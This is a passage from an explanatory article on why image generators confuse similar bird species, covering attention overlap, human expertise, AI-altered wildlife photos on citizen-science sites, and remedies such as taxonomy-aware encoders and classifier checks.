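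### Two siblings in one picture

Prompts that name two similar things cause a further problem. In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) compared pairs of sibling concepts with unrelated pairs in Stable Diffusion 2.0. They used WordNet to find siblings among 28 everyday objects and animals, then generated images from 1,000 prompts such as "a giraffe and a zebra" or "a cake and a bus", about half of which named siblings. Three people selected the objects they saw in each image from the list of 28.

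Both objects appeared in 61% of the images for unrelated pairs and 52% for siblings. The difference is statistically significant but fairly modest, and the model often left out at least one object even when the pair was unrelated. For "a giraffe and a zebra", it tended to draw only one of the animals.

The researchers also measured which parts of each image responded to each word, using the denoiser's *cross-attention*, its connections between regions of the image and words in the prompt. They calculated the overlap for each pair of words by dividing the area that responded to both by the area that responded to either. The overlap averaged 46.7% for siblings and 22.9% for unrelated pairs. The model drew both objects in 72% to 78% of images when the overlap was low, but in only 10% to 36% when it was high.

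This doesn't prove that overlap causes the failures. If the picture contains only a zebra, the word "giraffe" may respond to the zebra because there is no giraffe. Wei and colleagues' later experiments are more informative because they changed the overlap during drawing.

Wei and colleagues wrote 30 prompts with two similar subjects, 30 with three and 30 with four, and generated 100 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. They checked whether every subject was present using GPT-4o mini on half of the images and Grounding DINO, a model that locates named objects, on all of them.

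| Similar subjects in the prompt | All present, according to GPT-4o mini | All present, according to Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 68.2% | 53.1% |
| Three | 31.2% | 37.9% |
| Four | 22.5% | 33.1% |

The judges disagree by up to 15 points, so the exact rates are uncertain. The test also had no matching set of unrelated subjects, so some of the drop from two subjects to four may come simply from asking for more subjects. Wei and colleagues report that the model handles ordinary pairs such as "a frog and a bench" well, but they give no success rate.

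They trace the failures to three causes. For a bear and a panda, the earlier layers of the denoiser hadn't separated the two words, so the model drew two pandas. For a cat and a dog, the CLIP and T5 embeddings pointed to different parts of the image. For a duck and a goose, the shapes are so alike that both words were matched to the same part of the image, even though the two encoders were consistent with each other.

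The researchers then adjusted the noisy image during the first half of the steps so that the words corresponded to separate regions, and those regions were consistent across layers and encoders. If the overlap at step 5 was still too large, the program started again and kept one subject out of the overlapping area. As scored by GPT-4o mini, this raised the success rate from 68.2% to 90.9% for two subjects and from 31.2% to 80.2% for three. The method makes several changes at once, so these figures don't isolate the effect of overlap. But in a separate breakdown for three subjects, penalising overlap added 8.6 points as measured by Grounding DINO, so overlap seems to be at least part of the cause of the failures.

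Subjects can also blend without either one disappearing. *CoCoNO* (2024) shows an image of two parrots with monkey-like feet, generated with an earlier correction method from a prompt for a parrot and a monkey. The model had matched both words to the same part of the image. This is a single example, but the error closely resembles a dove with a gull's bill.

Newer generators still mix up the things in a prompt. In *Follow the Flow* (2025), meaning leaked from one item to another in 79% of test prompts for FLUX.1-dev and 94% for FLUX.1-schnell, a faster version. Encoding each item separately reduced these figures to 20% and 14%, so much of the mixing happened in the text encoder, before drawing began. *Follow the Flow* also reports similar effects in Google's Nano Banana. *MultiBind* (2026) reports that subjects swap and blend attributes in recent systems, including OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5,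 but it doesn't compare sibling concepts with unrelated ones.

No published study seems to have repeated the comparison by Tang and colleagues on the generators in use in late 2026. Their list of objects also didn't distinguish between kinds of bird, and a zebra and a giraffe are much easier to tell apart than a dove and a gull. A prompt for "a dove and a gull" might therefore fail more often than the 2022 figures suggest, or less often in a newer system. A prompt for "a dove" names only one bird, so a gull in that picture can't come from two words competing for the same place.

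## Why does the wrong bird look right?

The wrong bird looks right to most people because the features they check are correct. A gull drawn instead of a dove has wings, feathers and a beak in the right places. It is also white, which many people expect of a dove because they have seen the same peace symbols and wedding pictures that the model was trained on. To notice the mistake, a viewer has to look at the shape of the bill or the webbing between the toes, and someone who doesn't know birds well has little reason to. Automatic quality scores, as described earlier, miss these errors too.

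### Bird experts and dog experts

Most people shown a picture of a bird call it a "bird", a name at the basic level described earlier. Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, tested whether experience changes this. For each of three experiments, they recruited 12 bird experts and 12 dog experts, all with at least ten years' experience. Everyone answered questions about both animals, so each group served as novices in the other's field.

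In the first experiment, participants had two minutes to list the characteristics of each animal named on a sheet. The names included "animal", "bird", "robin", "crow", "jay" and "cardinal". The researchers counted a characteristic as new only if the person hadn't already listed it for a broader category, so "has wings" counted as new for "bird" but not for "robin". The table shows the average number of new characteristics.

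| Type of characteristic | Bird experts: "bird" | Bird experts: one kind of bird | Dog experts: "bird" | Dog experts: one kind of bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and habitat | 4.17 | 5.06 | 4.50 | 3.15 |
| Body parts | 3.41 | 1.44 | 3.17 | 1.33 |
| Size and colour | 0.42 | 1.54 | 0.50 | 1.40 |

The dog experts listed about as many characteristics for birds in general as the birdwatchers did. For a particular kind of bird, they added about six new characteristics, compared with the birdwatchers' eight.

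The birdwatchers and the dog experts listed a similar number of body parts for each kind, but the birdwatchers described the parts more often. They gave 1.25 described parts per kind, such as an elongated beak, while the dog experts gave 0.58. Descriptions matter for generated pictures because gulls and doves both have beaks, and mentioning a beak without describing it doesn't distinguish them.

The widest gap was in behaviour and habitat. A still picture shows little behaviour, but it can show the wrong habitat. For example, Australian Photography's *Researchers warn AI could be undermining wildlife photography* includes a ChatGPT image of a kookaburra, an Australian bird, in a setting that looks North American.

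The second experiment measured how people name pictures when they answer quickly. Participants saw 86 pictures of everyday things, including four birds and four dogs, at a rate of about one every two seconds. Birdwatchers gave the birds specific names, such as "robin", 74% of the time. Outside their own field, the two groups together used specific names only 21% of the time.

Participants usually knew the specific names, despite that low figure. When Tanaka and Taylor later asked them to name the animals outside their field specifically, only 3% of the trials had to be dropped because someone didn't know the name. People knew what a robin looked like, but "bird" was the first word that came to mind. A viewer who could tell a dove from a gull may likewise see a white bird and not consider which kind it is.

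The third experiment most closely resembles prompting an image generator. Participants read a name, saw a picture two and a half seconds later, and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. The eight birds included a pigeon. When the name and picture were of different birds, such as "crow" before a picture of a robin, birdwatchers took 704 milliseconds on average to reject the match and dog experts took 955. When one was a bird and the other a dog, the times were much closer, at 755 and 795 milliseconds.

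The novices were slower but usually right. When a specific name didn't match the picture, people made mistakes 11% of the time outside their field and 7% of the time within it. Most people can apparently spot a wrong bird if asked to check.

However, the task was easier than judging a generated dove. The researchers gave participants a list of the animals beforehand and chose mismatched pairs that looked as different as possible. They also used pictures of real birds, so the experiment can't show how often people miss a bird with features from two species.

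Expertise may also affect how people judge AI pictures. The Star's *Why scientists are worried about AI-generated photos of animals* (2025) reports a warning from the Heinz Sielmann Foundation, a German conservation group, that experts usually spot the errors easily while lay people often believe the images are real. This fits Tanaka and Taylor's results, but it is a general observation from a campaigning organisation. Research on the effects of such images is recent. SciTechDaily describes a qualitative paper published in *Conservation Biology* in September 2025 as opening a new line of study.

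### Convincing birds of no known species

A generated bird can look like a member of a familiar group even if it matches no real species. Stephen Menzie produced several such birds in Adobe Photoshop for *AI-generated images and their impact on birding*, published in *British Birds* in July 2024. He gave the software a photograph of a common sandpiper and asked for a wading bird with a crest. The result had its feathers in more or less the right places and plumage close to that of many real waders. Menzie suspected that many birdwatchers wouldn't question it if they saw it in a guide to a region they had never visited.

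His point suggests a limit to expertise. An expert can reject a bird as the wrong species only by knowing what the right ones look like, and few people know every wader in the world. Tanaka and Taylor found a similar limit in their dog experts, who gave specific names to only 40% of the dogs. Only one of the experts had worked directly with the breeds in the pictures.

Menzie also asked for a sharp-tailed sandpiper at Titchwell, a nature reserve in England. The picture was very realistic, but it showed neither that species nor that place. In the picture of finches on sunflowers described earlier, one bird in the background was a shapeless blur, and another had a leg at a painful angle. Anyone can see these flaws, but only by inspecting each bird separately.

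The software also changed pictures of real birds in ways that only a specialist would notice. When Menzie asked it to remove a rock in front of a black redstart, it had to invent the bird's lower half. It drew a convincing body but left out the red under the tail. Someone studying how that colour varies could have mistaken the picture for evidence of an unusual population. The software also added a chick beside the redstart, but that change was easy to notice.

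In another trial, Menzie cropped off the wing-tip of a European honey-buzzard and asked Photoshop to restore it. One of the three versions had an additional long feather at the tip, which made the wing broader, like that of the crested honey-buzzard, a related species. A careful viewer could compare the restored wing with the bird's other wing, which was real, but a bird generated from a prompt has no real wing to check against.

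These trials are more than two years old, and newer software may do better, but similar errors were still appearing in 2025. That April, a Singapore birdwatching site posted AI pictures of local birds as an April Fools' joke. *New AI tools will change birding* (Narayanswamy, 2025) reports that the oriental magpie-robin came out as an oriental magpie. The two birds aren't close relatives, but both are black and white with long tails, and their names share a word. A greater coucal, a large member of the cuckoo family, had two tails. Any viewer who counts the tails can spot that error, but someone who has never seen a magpie-robin wouldn't notice the wrong bird.

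Some errors may make a bird look more convincing to a non-expert. The bird-recording site eBird describes an AI tool that "enhanced" a photograph of a grasshopper sparrow. The tool removed the food from the bird's bill, drew a false lower bill in its place and added a dark stripe at the side of the throat. Many sparrows have this stripe, but grasshopper sparrows don't. A viewer who knows roughly what sparrows look like could find the altered bird more typical, and therefore more believable, than the real one.

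The Star's report describes a similar effect with body proportions. According to the Heinz Sielmann Foundation, generators often give animals larger heads and eyes, which makes them look cuter. Since a small head helps distinguish doves from other birds, this change may make a dove more appealing but harder to identify. Menzie noticed that generated birds often attract more likes and comments online than photographs of real ones. He also saw people accuse a photographer of faking a picture of the rufous-crested coquette, a real hummingbird with showy plumage. Viewers seem to judge whether a bird is real partly by how ordinary it looks, which is unreliable.

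### The oriole that became a blackbird

Experts can often recognise a fake from faulty anatomy. Ryan's *The Creatures Born From Code* describes a picture of a willow tit that appeared on a Scottish birding site in November 2025 and attracted attention because the species is extremely rare in northeast Scotland. Alexander Lees, a bird specialist at Manchester Metropolitan University, identified it as a fake from its deformed feet and beak. The mantis specialist Kris Anderson spotted an invented insect on iNaturalist from its head shape, antennae and body patterns.

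The Brazilian record described earlier was harder to catch because the altered bird looked like a normal member of another species, the red-winged blackbird. The Next Web's *A rare bird appeared in Brazil. AI had put it there* reports that the real bird was an epaulet oriole, and that nobody had recorded the red-winged blackbird, a North American species, in that part of central Brazil. The photographer had asked an AI tool to improve the picture and had not meant to deceive anyone. iNaturalist later hid the image.

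Lees and colleagues discussed the case in *Citizen science platforms must mitigate against the threat of generative AI*, a commentary in *Nature Ecology & Evolution* in July 2026. To show how easily the change can happen, they gave Google's Gemini 3 another photograph of an epaulet oriole with the instruction "make this look better". The photograph, by David Theobald, came from the Macaulay Library, a wildlife archive linked to eBird. Their figure caption, reprinted by eBird, describes the result as an almost perfect red-winged blackbird.

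Press accounts of what changed differ but are compatible. Ryan describes the researchers' version as having a flash of red added to the wing, while Digital Camera World's *Wildlife photographers' "obsession" with image quality could be detrimental to birding research* reports that AI removed the yellow from the original iNaturalist photograph. The caption names no colours. An epaulet oriole is mostly black with a shoulder patch that is often yellow, while a male red-winged blackbird is black with a red patch, so replacing yellow with red would fit both accounts.

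It is also unclear which tool the photographer used. Australian Photography names Gemini, and the Chinese commentary cited earlier mentions a Google tool, but The Next Web and Ryan don't identify the tool he used. Some accounts may have confused the original edit with the researchers' test.

The direction of the error fits the earlier explanation about rarity, because web collections probably contain many more captioned photographs of the red-winged blackbird than of the epaulet oriole. The researchers' test shows that the change can happen with an ordinary instruction, but one edited photograph can't show how often it happens or confirm the cause.

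Lees and colleagues also had Gemini create a red-winged blackbird from a written prompt. They saw no obvious sign that it was artificial, although it seemed to have fewer than the usual 12 tail feathers. They expected the edited oriole to fool both expert ornithologists and image classifiers. They don't report testing either group, but the prediction is plausible because knowing what blackbirds look like doesn't help identify a fake whose visible traits all match the species.

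An expert could much more easily catch a gull labelled "dove", because the picture wouldn't match the label. In the Brazilian case, the label and the picture matched, but both were wrong. The best clue was the location. "Nobody is falling for a toucan sighting in Siberia," Lees told *The Guardian*, in a remark The Next Web repeats. But if the AI tool had turned the oriole into another common Brazilian bird, experts would have had little reason to look for the original photograph.

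### How many altered photographs are there?

The Next Web reports that users have flagged about 1,400 of the more than 610 million images on iNaturalist for AI use, or roughly one in 436,000. About 600 of those flags are for fully generated images. These numbers count only the images that people noticed and reported, not all the altered images on the site. Nobody knows what proportion users catch, but even if they had flagged only one altered image in a hundred, the total would be 140,000, which is still only about one in 4,400.

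The flags also probably undercount edited photographs more than complete fakes. Lees thinks that pictures altered by noise reduction and "beautifying" are likely much more common than generated images passed off as real sightings. Yet the roughly 800 other flags only slightly outnumber those for fully generated images. This may be because subtle edits, such as the sparrow's added stripe, leave fewer visible clues.

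The commentary reports finding several hundred suspect images across iNaturalist, the Macaulay Library and WikiAves, a Brazilian site. These confirm that the problem extends beyond one record, but they don't provide a better estimate of its size.

### Rules for wildlife photographs

Both iNaturalist and eBird distinguish between invented pictures and real ones that someone has altered too much.

| Site | Fully generated image | Real photograph altered too much |
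|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | Hidden | Downgraded to "casual" and kept out of research databases |
| eBird and the Macaulay Library | Tagged "Artificial" and visible only to the contributor and staff | Tagged "Over-edited" but still public, or tagged "Artificial" if it no longer reliably shows the animal |

eBird's policy allows cropping, ordinary adjustments to colour and exposure, and moderate sharpening. It permits AI noise reduction only at very low levels that don't invent detail. Contributors may not use chatbots or AI "enhance" tools to reconstruct a bird, or remove a branch in front of it. In 2024, Menzie suspected that nearly everyone would accept his removal of two small branches from a hummingbird photograph, but eBird's rules now prohibit that edit.

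The policy protects individual sightings and also Merlin, a popular app that identifies birds. Merlin is trained on photographs in the Macaulay Library, so photographs that don't match their species labels could make it less accurate. Contributors who correct a single mistake face no further penalty, but eBird can hide all records from those who repeatedly violate the policy, so the public can't see them.

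Enforcing the rules still depends on someone recognising the altered bird, and eBird acknowledges that its curators could find the sparrow very hard to spot. It therefore asks photographers to upload blurry pictures as they are and to keep the camera data in the file. Birdwatchers without a photograph can submit a written description or a sketch made at the time.

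## What makes a generator draw the right bird?

The most successful remedy so far gives an image generator extra information from a model trained on photographs of named species. Better wording, further training, reference photographs and automatic checks can also help. Each remedy changes a different part of the process, so its results are evidence of where the error comes from. For example, if a longer prompt produces the right bird, the generator could already draw that bird and the short prompt caused the error.

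### From the chatbot to the image generator

A chatbot can list a dove's small head, slender bill and stout body, then return a picture of some other white bird. This can happen when one model writes the description and another draws the picture. The language model writes a prompt and sends it to the image generator, as ChatGPT did with DALL·E 3. The generator receives only that prompt, so if the prompt is "a graceful white dove in flight", the generator gets none of the details about the head, bill or body.

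Even a prompt that asks for a slender bill may not be enough, because "slender" has no fixed meaning. A gull's bill is slender compared with a parrot's. The generator needs to have learned from captioned images what a slender bill looks like on a dove.

A simple test can help separate these problems. The user generates several pictures of "a dove", then several more with the chatbot's list of traits added to the prompt. If the birds improve, the short prompt had left out something the generator could use. If they don't, the generator probably can't turn those words into the right shapes. One picture of each isn't enough, because a generator that draws the wrong bird 30% of the time will usually get a single picture right.

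In systems that generate images natively, such as GPT-4o, the network that writes about a dove also helps to produce its picture. In principle, the network can use everything it has computed about the word "dove" when it draws the bill.

Describing and drawing are still different tasks, even within one network. A model can write "slender bill" by predicting two common words, but to draw one it has to produce the right curve, at the right size, on a bird that may be facing any direction. Training on text improves the description without necessarily improving the drawing, much as many people can describe a bicycle but draw its frame wrongly.

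A good test of this gap would ask one model to describe each bird on a list of species, identify it in real photographs and then draw it. If the model described and identified a bird correctly but drew it wrong, the cause probably wouldn't be a lack of knowledge about the species. For commercial chatbots, it would also help to see the full prompt that reaches the image generator. Without it, researchers couldn't tell whether a wrong bird came from a poor prompt or poor drawing.

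### Adding a definition to the prompt

In their WordNet benchmark, Moskvoretskii and colleagues gave each generator the name of a concept, either alone or followed by a dictionary definition, as in "An image of cigar lighter (a lighter for cigars or cigarettes)". Human judges then chose between pictures from two generators.

Most generators won more of these comparisons when the prompts included definitions. The trend was weaker when GPT-4o mini judged, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Kandinsky 3 won noticeably less often. The number of wins is a weak measure of how much the pictures improved, because every generator received the definitions and each win for one generator counted as a loss for another.

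The researchers also calculated FID, the image-quality measure described earlier, by comparing the generated images with pictures from Wikimedia Commons. Lower scores are better.

| Generator | FID, name only | FID, name and definition |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFloyd | 131 | 62 |
| Hunyuan-DiT | 85 | 67 |
| Kandinsky 3 | 75 | 64 |
| FLUX | 72 | 68 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 60 | 59 |
| SDXL Turbo | 65 | 89 |

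The effect ranged from very large to negligible, and SDXL Turbo's results got worse. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suspect that this model, a compressed version of Stable Diffusion XL, handles longer prompts poorly. They also note that FID in this test measures how closely the pictures resemble the Wikimedia ones, not whether they show the right concept.

Specificity is the benchmark's measure of how well a picture separates a concept from its siblings. The benchmark doesn't compare specificity with and without definitions, so it can't show whether a definition makes a dove look less like a gull. The researchers also observed that generators often draw the parent concept instead of the specific one, but they used prompts without definitions, so it is unclear how often a definition would have fixed the problem.

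Definitions seem most useful when a word has several meanings. A definition was enough to make Stable Diffusion draw dogs instead of butterflies for "papillon", as described earlier. But a strong association with a word's usual meaning can still lead to the wrong image despite the definition. Moskvoretskii and colleagues give the example of "landscape" in its figurative sense, which WordNet defines as an extensive mental viewpoint.

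For birds, the content of the definition is also a problem. WordNet defines a dove as any of numerous small pigeons, and a mourning dove partly by its mournful call. Neither definition mentions a bill, and a picture can't show a call. A field-guide description would give the generator more visual detail. It would also help guidance, which can amplify the bill only if the prompt changes how the generator draws it.

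A long list of traits could cause other errors. Early text encoders often failed to match colours to the right objects, so a prompt for a bird with a dark bill, a pale head and black bars on its wings might produce a bird with a black head and a pale bill.

### How TaxaAdapter adds information about species

Another approach gives the generator information that the prompt doesn't contain. Khurana and colleagues' TaxaAdapter does this with a second text encoder, usually the one from BioCLIP, the CLIP relative trained on species photographs and their taxonomic names. TaxaAdapter raised species accuracy to about 60% in the tests described earlier.

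BioCLIP's encoder turns a species' full classification, from kingdom to species, into an embedding. A small trainable network then converts this embedding into a form the denoiser can use. Stable Diffusion's original CLIP encoder processes the ordinary prompt.

The two sources reach the image through separate attention branches. In each branch, a region of the unfinished image supplies a *query*, and each piece of information from the encoder has a *key* and a *value*. The network compares the query with the keys to decide how much of each value to use. If one key gets a weight of 0.8 and another gets 0.2, the result contains 80% of the first value and 20% of the other. TaxaAdapter then adds the results from the two branches:

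$$Z = \text{Att}(Q, K_{\text{text}}, V_{\text{text}}) + \lambda\,\text{Att}(Q, K_{\text{taxa}}, V_{\text{taxa}})$$

*Q*, *K* and *V* are the queries, keys and values, and *Z* is the combined result. The weight *λ* controls the strength of the species branch. At *λ* = 0, the system works like ordinary Stable Diffusion. Khurana and colleagues used *λ* = 1 for training and for their accuracy tests. They used 0.5 when they wanted the prompt to control the pose, setting or style, because a stronger species branch makes the generator less responsive to the rest of the prompt.

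During training, the original generator stays *frozen*, meaning its parameters don't change. The program trains only the small conversion network and the new attention layers, using the noise-prediction task described earlier. Together they have about 22 million parameters, compared with about 860 million in Stable Diffusion. Training them on a dataset of fish took about one day, while training the whole generator took about six.

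Khurana and colleagues also looked at which parts of the image responded to each level of the classification. The family name mostly affected the overall body, the genus name affected the head more, and the species name affected details such as the eyes and beak. This pattern fits how biologists separate close relatives, but the examples were selected, and they don't prove that the model used those parts to get the species right.

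The species branch has no rule against birds that don't exist. When the researchers made up a species by combining the genus name of *Oenanthe familiaris* with the species name of *Ploceus ocularis*, the generator drew a bird with the black eye line of *Ploceus ocularis*.

The system also often fails when a prompt puts a bird in an unusual setting, such as a Brewer's sparrow on the roof of a car, because its training photographs rarely show the species in such places. It can blur fine markings when it has few training photographs of a species or the bird appears very small in them.

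### Is it the photographs, the encoder or the architecture?

Unlike ordinary Stable Diffusion, TaxaAdapter was trained on labelled photographs of species and has a specialised encoder and a new attention branch. Khurana and colleagues tested some of these changes separately on birds. They trained several systems on 1,500 species and tested them on 650, one from each genus.

The last column gives the BioCLIP score, which measures how closely a picture matches the species' taxonomic name.

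| System | FID | BioCLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, unchanged | 55.38 | 13.57 |
| Fine-tuned with LoRA, original CLIP encoder | 24.74 | 17.49 |
| Fine-tuned with LoRA, BioCLIP in place of CLIP | 74.60 | 10.08 |
| Additional branch with CLIP | 29.16 | 24.91 |
| Additional branch with BioCLIP | 17.08 | 29.12 |
| Additional branch with TaxaBind | 16.61 | 29.42 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score by only about 4 points. Training on the photographs greatly improved the general look of the pictures, as measured by FID, but improved the match between picture and species much less. Fine-tuning also helped only a little in the earlier accuracy test on 156 species.

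Training more of the network doesn't seem to solve the problem either. On 200 fish species, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a BioCLIP score of 3.35. LoRA, which trains only small added components, raised the score to 7.61. Training the whole generator raised it only slightly more, to 8.31.

Adding the attention branch with an ordinary CLIP encoder made a bigger difference, raising the score on birds from 17.49 to 24.91. This system used the same encoder and bird photographs as the fine-tuned one. CLIP's embeddings of species names must therefore contain some information that distinguishes the species, even if the original generator couldn't use it well. Part of the problem seems to be the connection between the encoder and the denoiser.

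Replacing CLIP with BioCLIP in the additional branch raised the score by another 4 points. This supports the value of a specialised encoder, which Khurana and colleagues conclude is critical, but adding the branch produced a larger gain. The size of that larger gain is hard to interpret because LoRA and the new branch train different parts of the system and may not have the same capacity to learn.

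Replacing CLIP directly with BioCLIP gave the worst result, a score below that of the unchanged generator. Stable Diffusion's denoiser had learned to work with CLIP's embeddings, and fine-tuning wasn't enough to adapt it to new ones. Better species information helped only when it reached the denoiser in a form the denoiser could use.

A separate test on 500 species of plants, animals and fungi shows that the connection also affects species accuracy. The complete system drew the right species 62.0% of the time. Without the branch for ordinary text, accuracy fell to 56.4%. It fell further, to 48.4%, when the researchers averaged the text and species embeddings and sent them through one attention branch.

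These comparisons can't separate the effect of the encoder's design from the effect of its labelled training data. BioCLIP is better with species largely because it was trained on a huge collection of named species photographs, so switching to it also brings in more labelled data. Researchers could separate the two effects by training encoders of different designs on the same photographs, then putting each one in the same attention branch.

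The same problem affects the tests on rare species. For 5,000 species with only one training photograph each, TaxaAdapter's BioCLIP score was 18.63, compared with 9.14 for ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.5. That is a useful improvement for rare birds, but BioCLIP may have seen other photographs of the same species during its own training, so the result doesn't show that one photograph was enough.

BioCLIP both supplies information to the generator and calculates the bird scores. Khurana and colleagues consider the scores independent because they didn't train any generator to raise them, but the shared encoder could still give their system an advantage. This is less worrying because TaxaBind, another encoder trained on species, scored slightly higher than BioCLIP, and because FID, which doesn't use BioCLIP, also improved.

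A bigger limitation is that the test included only one species per genus, since species in the same genus are often the hardest to tell apart. The researchers show pictures of two very similar birds from the genus *Pipilo* with the correct white spots on their wings, but a few good examples aren't enough to measure how often the system confuses such relatives.

A better underlying generator did little to improve how well the images matched the species. Moving TaxaAdapter from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Stable Diffusion XL improved FID from 17.08 to 13.39 but raised the BioCLIP score only from 29.12 to 29.54. Apparently, Stable Diffusion 1.5 could already draw most of the required features once it received enough information about them.

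### Training from broad groups to species

*TaxaDiffusion*, an earlier method by several of the same researchers, trains a generator on one level of the classification at a time, from kingdom to species, instead of giving it the full classification at once.

At each stage, photographs are labeled only down to the current level. A lion and a hyena share all their labels down to the order Carnivora, so the generator first learns what carnivores have in common. Doves and gulls would share the label "Aves" at the class stage and separate at the next, because they belong to different orders. By the last stage, the generator would only need to learn what distinguishes one dove species from others in its genus.

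The method uses LoRA to adapt Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the photographs. For each level of classification, it then trains a small module that processes CLIP's embedding of the name, freezing each module before training the next. The denoiser receives the sum of all the trained modules' outputs, so information about the species adds to information about broader groups.

This should help with rare species. A generator trained on only one photograph of a fish can learn the fish's general shape from relatives with many photographs, which leaves fewer details to learn. But this could cause errors if a species differs from its relatives in an unusual way, because one photograph may not be enough to override the shape the generator learned from the others.

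*TaxaDiffusion* also changes guidance by comparing the species with its kingdom instead of with an empty prompt. For a dove, this exaggerates what separates doves from animals in general but doesn't compare them directly with gulls. Comparing the dove's order with the gull's would target the difference between the two birds more closely.

On the 200 fish species, *TaxaDiffusion* had a BioCLIP score of 10.43, compared with 8.31 for full fine-tuning. The order of training may therefore help, though *TaxaDiffusion* also has modules that the fine-tuned generator lacks. TaxaAdapter scored 22.52, which suggests that a specialised encoder and a separate branch help much more.

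The comparison between the two methods may not be exact, because Khurana and colleagues copied the *TaxaDiffusion* score from the earlier work, and the two studies may have calculated it differently. On the set of 156 species, that score is 10.41, below the 15.52 that Khurana and colleagues report for ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### Reference photographs

A reference photograph can show the generator a bill's shape without words. If the generator then draws the bird correctly, it could already draw the bill but lacked information about its shape. The roughly 11,000 bird stickers mentioned at the beginning are a large but uncontrolled trial of this approach.

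According to the commentary by APPSO, a Chinese technology outlet, the developer collected photographs from iNaturalist and Wikimedia Commons, arranged them in three-by-three grids and had an image model redraw each species from its grid. The collection covered 11,064 species, which the developer later adjusted to 11,011 species and 91 subspecies to match an updated list.

Reference photographs didn't prevent errors. The developer's test pictures included the long-legged hummingbirds described earlier, birds with black irises that should have been red or blue-green, and birds with fused toes. Birdwatchers also compared the published stickers with real photographs and found mistakes, such as the wrong arrangement of small covering feathers and long flight feathers on the sulphur-crested cockatoo's folded wing.

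These faults mostly involve parts that are small or easily hidden, and a grid makes small parts harder to see. If the grid is 1,500 pixels wide, each photograph is 500 pixels wide, and an eye one-fiftieth of that width is 10 pixels wide. The grid may still show that the bird is a cockatoo but have too little detail to show its eye or toes clearly.

When a feature is missing from the photographs, the generator has to fill it in from what it learned in training. The peregrine falcon's thin claws, described earlier, are the clearest example. The hummingbirds' legs could have a similar cause, since sparrow-like legs are common among small birds, but the commentary isn't detailed enough to confirm this.

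For some less familiar species, the developer couldn't find good photographs and combined incomplete ones. The developer also used photographs regardless of their licence. Only 1,986 species had openly licensed reference photographs, while others had photographs marked non-commercial or "all rights reserved". For 2,017 species, the developer had recorded no licence. A project that used only openly licensed photographs would therefore need another source for most of the world's birds.

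Adding more photographs may not help unless someone chooses them well. According to the commentary, a skilled natural-history illustrator draws on observations of many individuals and deliberately emphasises the features that identify the species. A grid of nine photographs might contain the same features, but it doesn't show which ones matter. A useful set for a dove would include a clear side view of the bill, a close view of the feet, and both folded and open wings.

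The prompt can also make the generator draw a different bird from the one in the photograph. In *AI-generated images and their impact on birding*, Photoshop drew a wading bird of no known species from Menzie's sandpiper photograph because he had also asked for a crest. Even a request to improve a photograph can introduce parts from other species, Alexander Lees warns in the Irish Examiner's *AI-altered images on birdwatching forums are putting research at risk*.

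APPSO's commentary strongly criticizes the sticker project and says that no ornithologist had systematically reviewed the collection. The known errors therefore show what can go wrong with reference photographs, but they can't be used to estimate how many of the 11,000 birds are wrong.

### Checking the bird and drawing it again

A final option is to filter out the generator's mistakes. A *species classifier*, a model that names the species in a picture, can check each generated bird against the request. If the names don't match, the program discards the picture and tries again.

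Some invented figures show how much this could help. Suppose a generator draws the right species 20% of the time. The classifier accepts 70% of the correct pictures and 2% of the wrong ones. Among the pictures it accepts, the share that show the right species is:

$$\frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b} = \frac{0.2 \times 0.7}{0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.02} \approx 0.90$$

Here *p* is the share of generated pictures that are correct, *a* is the chance that the classifier accepts a correct picture, and *b* is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Checking raises accuracy from 20% to about 90%, but the program has to draw between six and seven pictures, on average, for each one it accepts.

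If the classifier misses the errors that the generator tends to make and accepts half of the wrong pictures instead of 2%, only 26% of the accepted pictures are correct. The program also stops sooner, after about two drawings on average, so the check appears to work well even though most of the accepted birds are wrong.

Redrawing also helps only if the generator sometimes gets the bird right. Three attempts have a 49% chance of producing at least one correct bird if the success rate is 20%, but only a 6% chance if it is 2%. If the generator has no useful information about a species, it could keep making the same mistake however many times it redraws the image.

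The sticker project used an AI reviewer in a similar way, though the reviewer gave each picture a score instead of naming the species. If a bird still failed after two redraws, the developer kept the version with the highest score. Almost a third of the first public collection, 3,388 pictures, scored below the project's pass mark of 80, and 109 of those scored below 70.

These low scores are consistent with a gap between recognising faults and avoiding them. The reviewer found faults in thousands of pictures that the image model didn't fix within the allowed attempts. Nobody appears to have checked the scores against experts' judgements, so some of the rejected birds may have been accurate and some of the accepted ones wrong.

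In November 2026, the developer checked the collection against a different AI standard and announced that every picture had passed. Without an expert comparison, it is unclear whether the pictures had improved or the new standard was easier to meet.

A generator and a reviewer can overlook the same missing information, as they did with a peregrine falcon sticker. The generator invented the hidden feet, and the reviewer didn't check whether the legs and toes were thick enough. The sticker looked convincing until birdwatchers compared it with photographs of real falcons.

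A species classifier might have missed this error too. It picks the species that best matches the whole picture, and a peregrine with thin claws may still look more like a peregrine than any other bird. Classifiers should be better at catching a gull drawn for "dove", because so many of its features belong to another family.

Menzie's crested wader matches no real species, but a classifier that must choose from a fixed list would still give it the name of a real bird. The classifier could reject pictures that fit none of the names well, but a strict threshold would also reject some good pictures. In Khurana and colleagues' tests, even real photographs got the right name only 72% of the time.

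The checker should also use different information from the generator. BioCLIP, for example, would be a poor choice for checking TaxaAdapter's pictures. If BioCLIP's embeddings barely separate two species of dove, TaxaAdapter might draw the wrong one and BioCLIP might accept it. A classifier trained independently on other photographs would be less likely to make the same mistake. A separate check of the bill, eyes and feet could catch errors that don't change the species it names.

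## Do these models have categories, or only degrees of similarity?

Language models separate broad kinds such as animals and plants fairly well, and they treat some properties as belonging to a kind, much as people do. It is harder to tell whether they have categories, because a model that stored only degrees of similarity would often give the same results. There is less evidence on image generators, and much of it comes from their mistakes.

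### Three possible answers

On the *similarity view*, a model stores only how close things are to one another, and "dove" is a region where many associations overlap. Such a model can give confident answers without a stored boundary, because it can turn small differences in similarity into near certainty. With CLIP's scale factor of 100, a photograph with a similarity of 0.30 to "dove" and 0.25 to "gull" gets odds of about 150 to 1 in favour of "dove". However, on this view the model has no separate rule that no gull is a dove.

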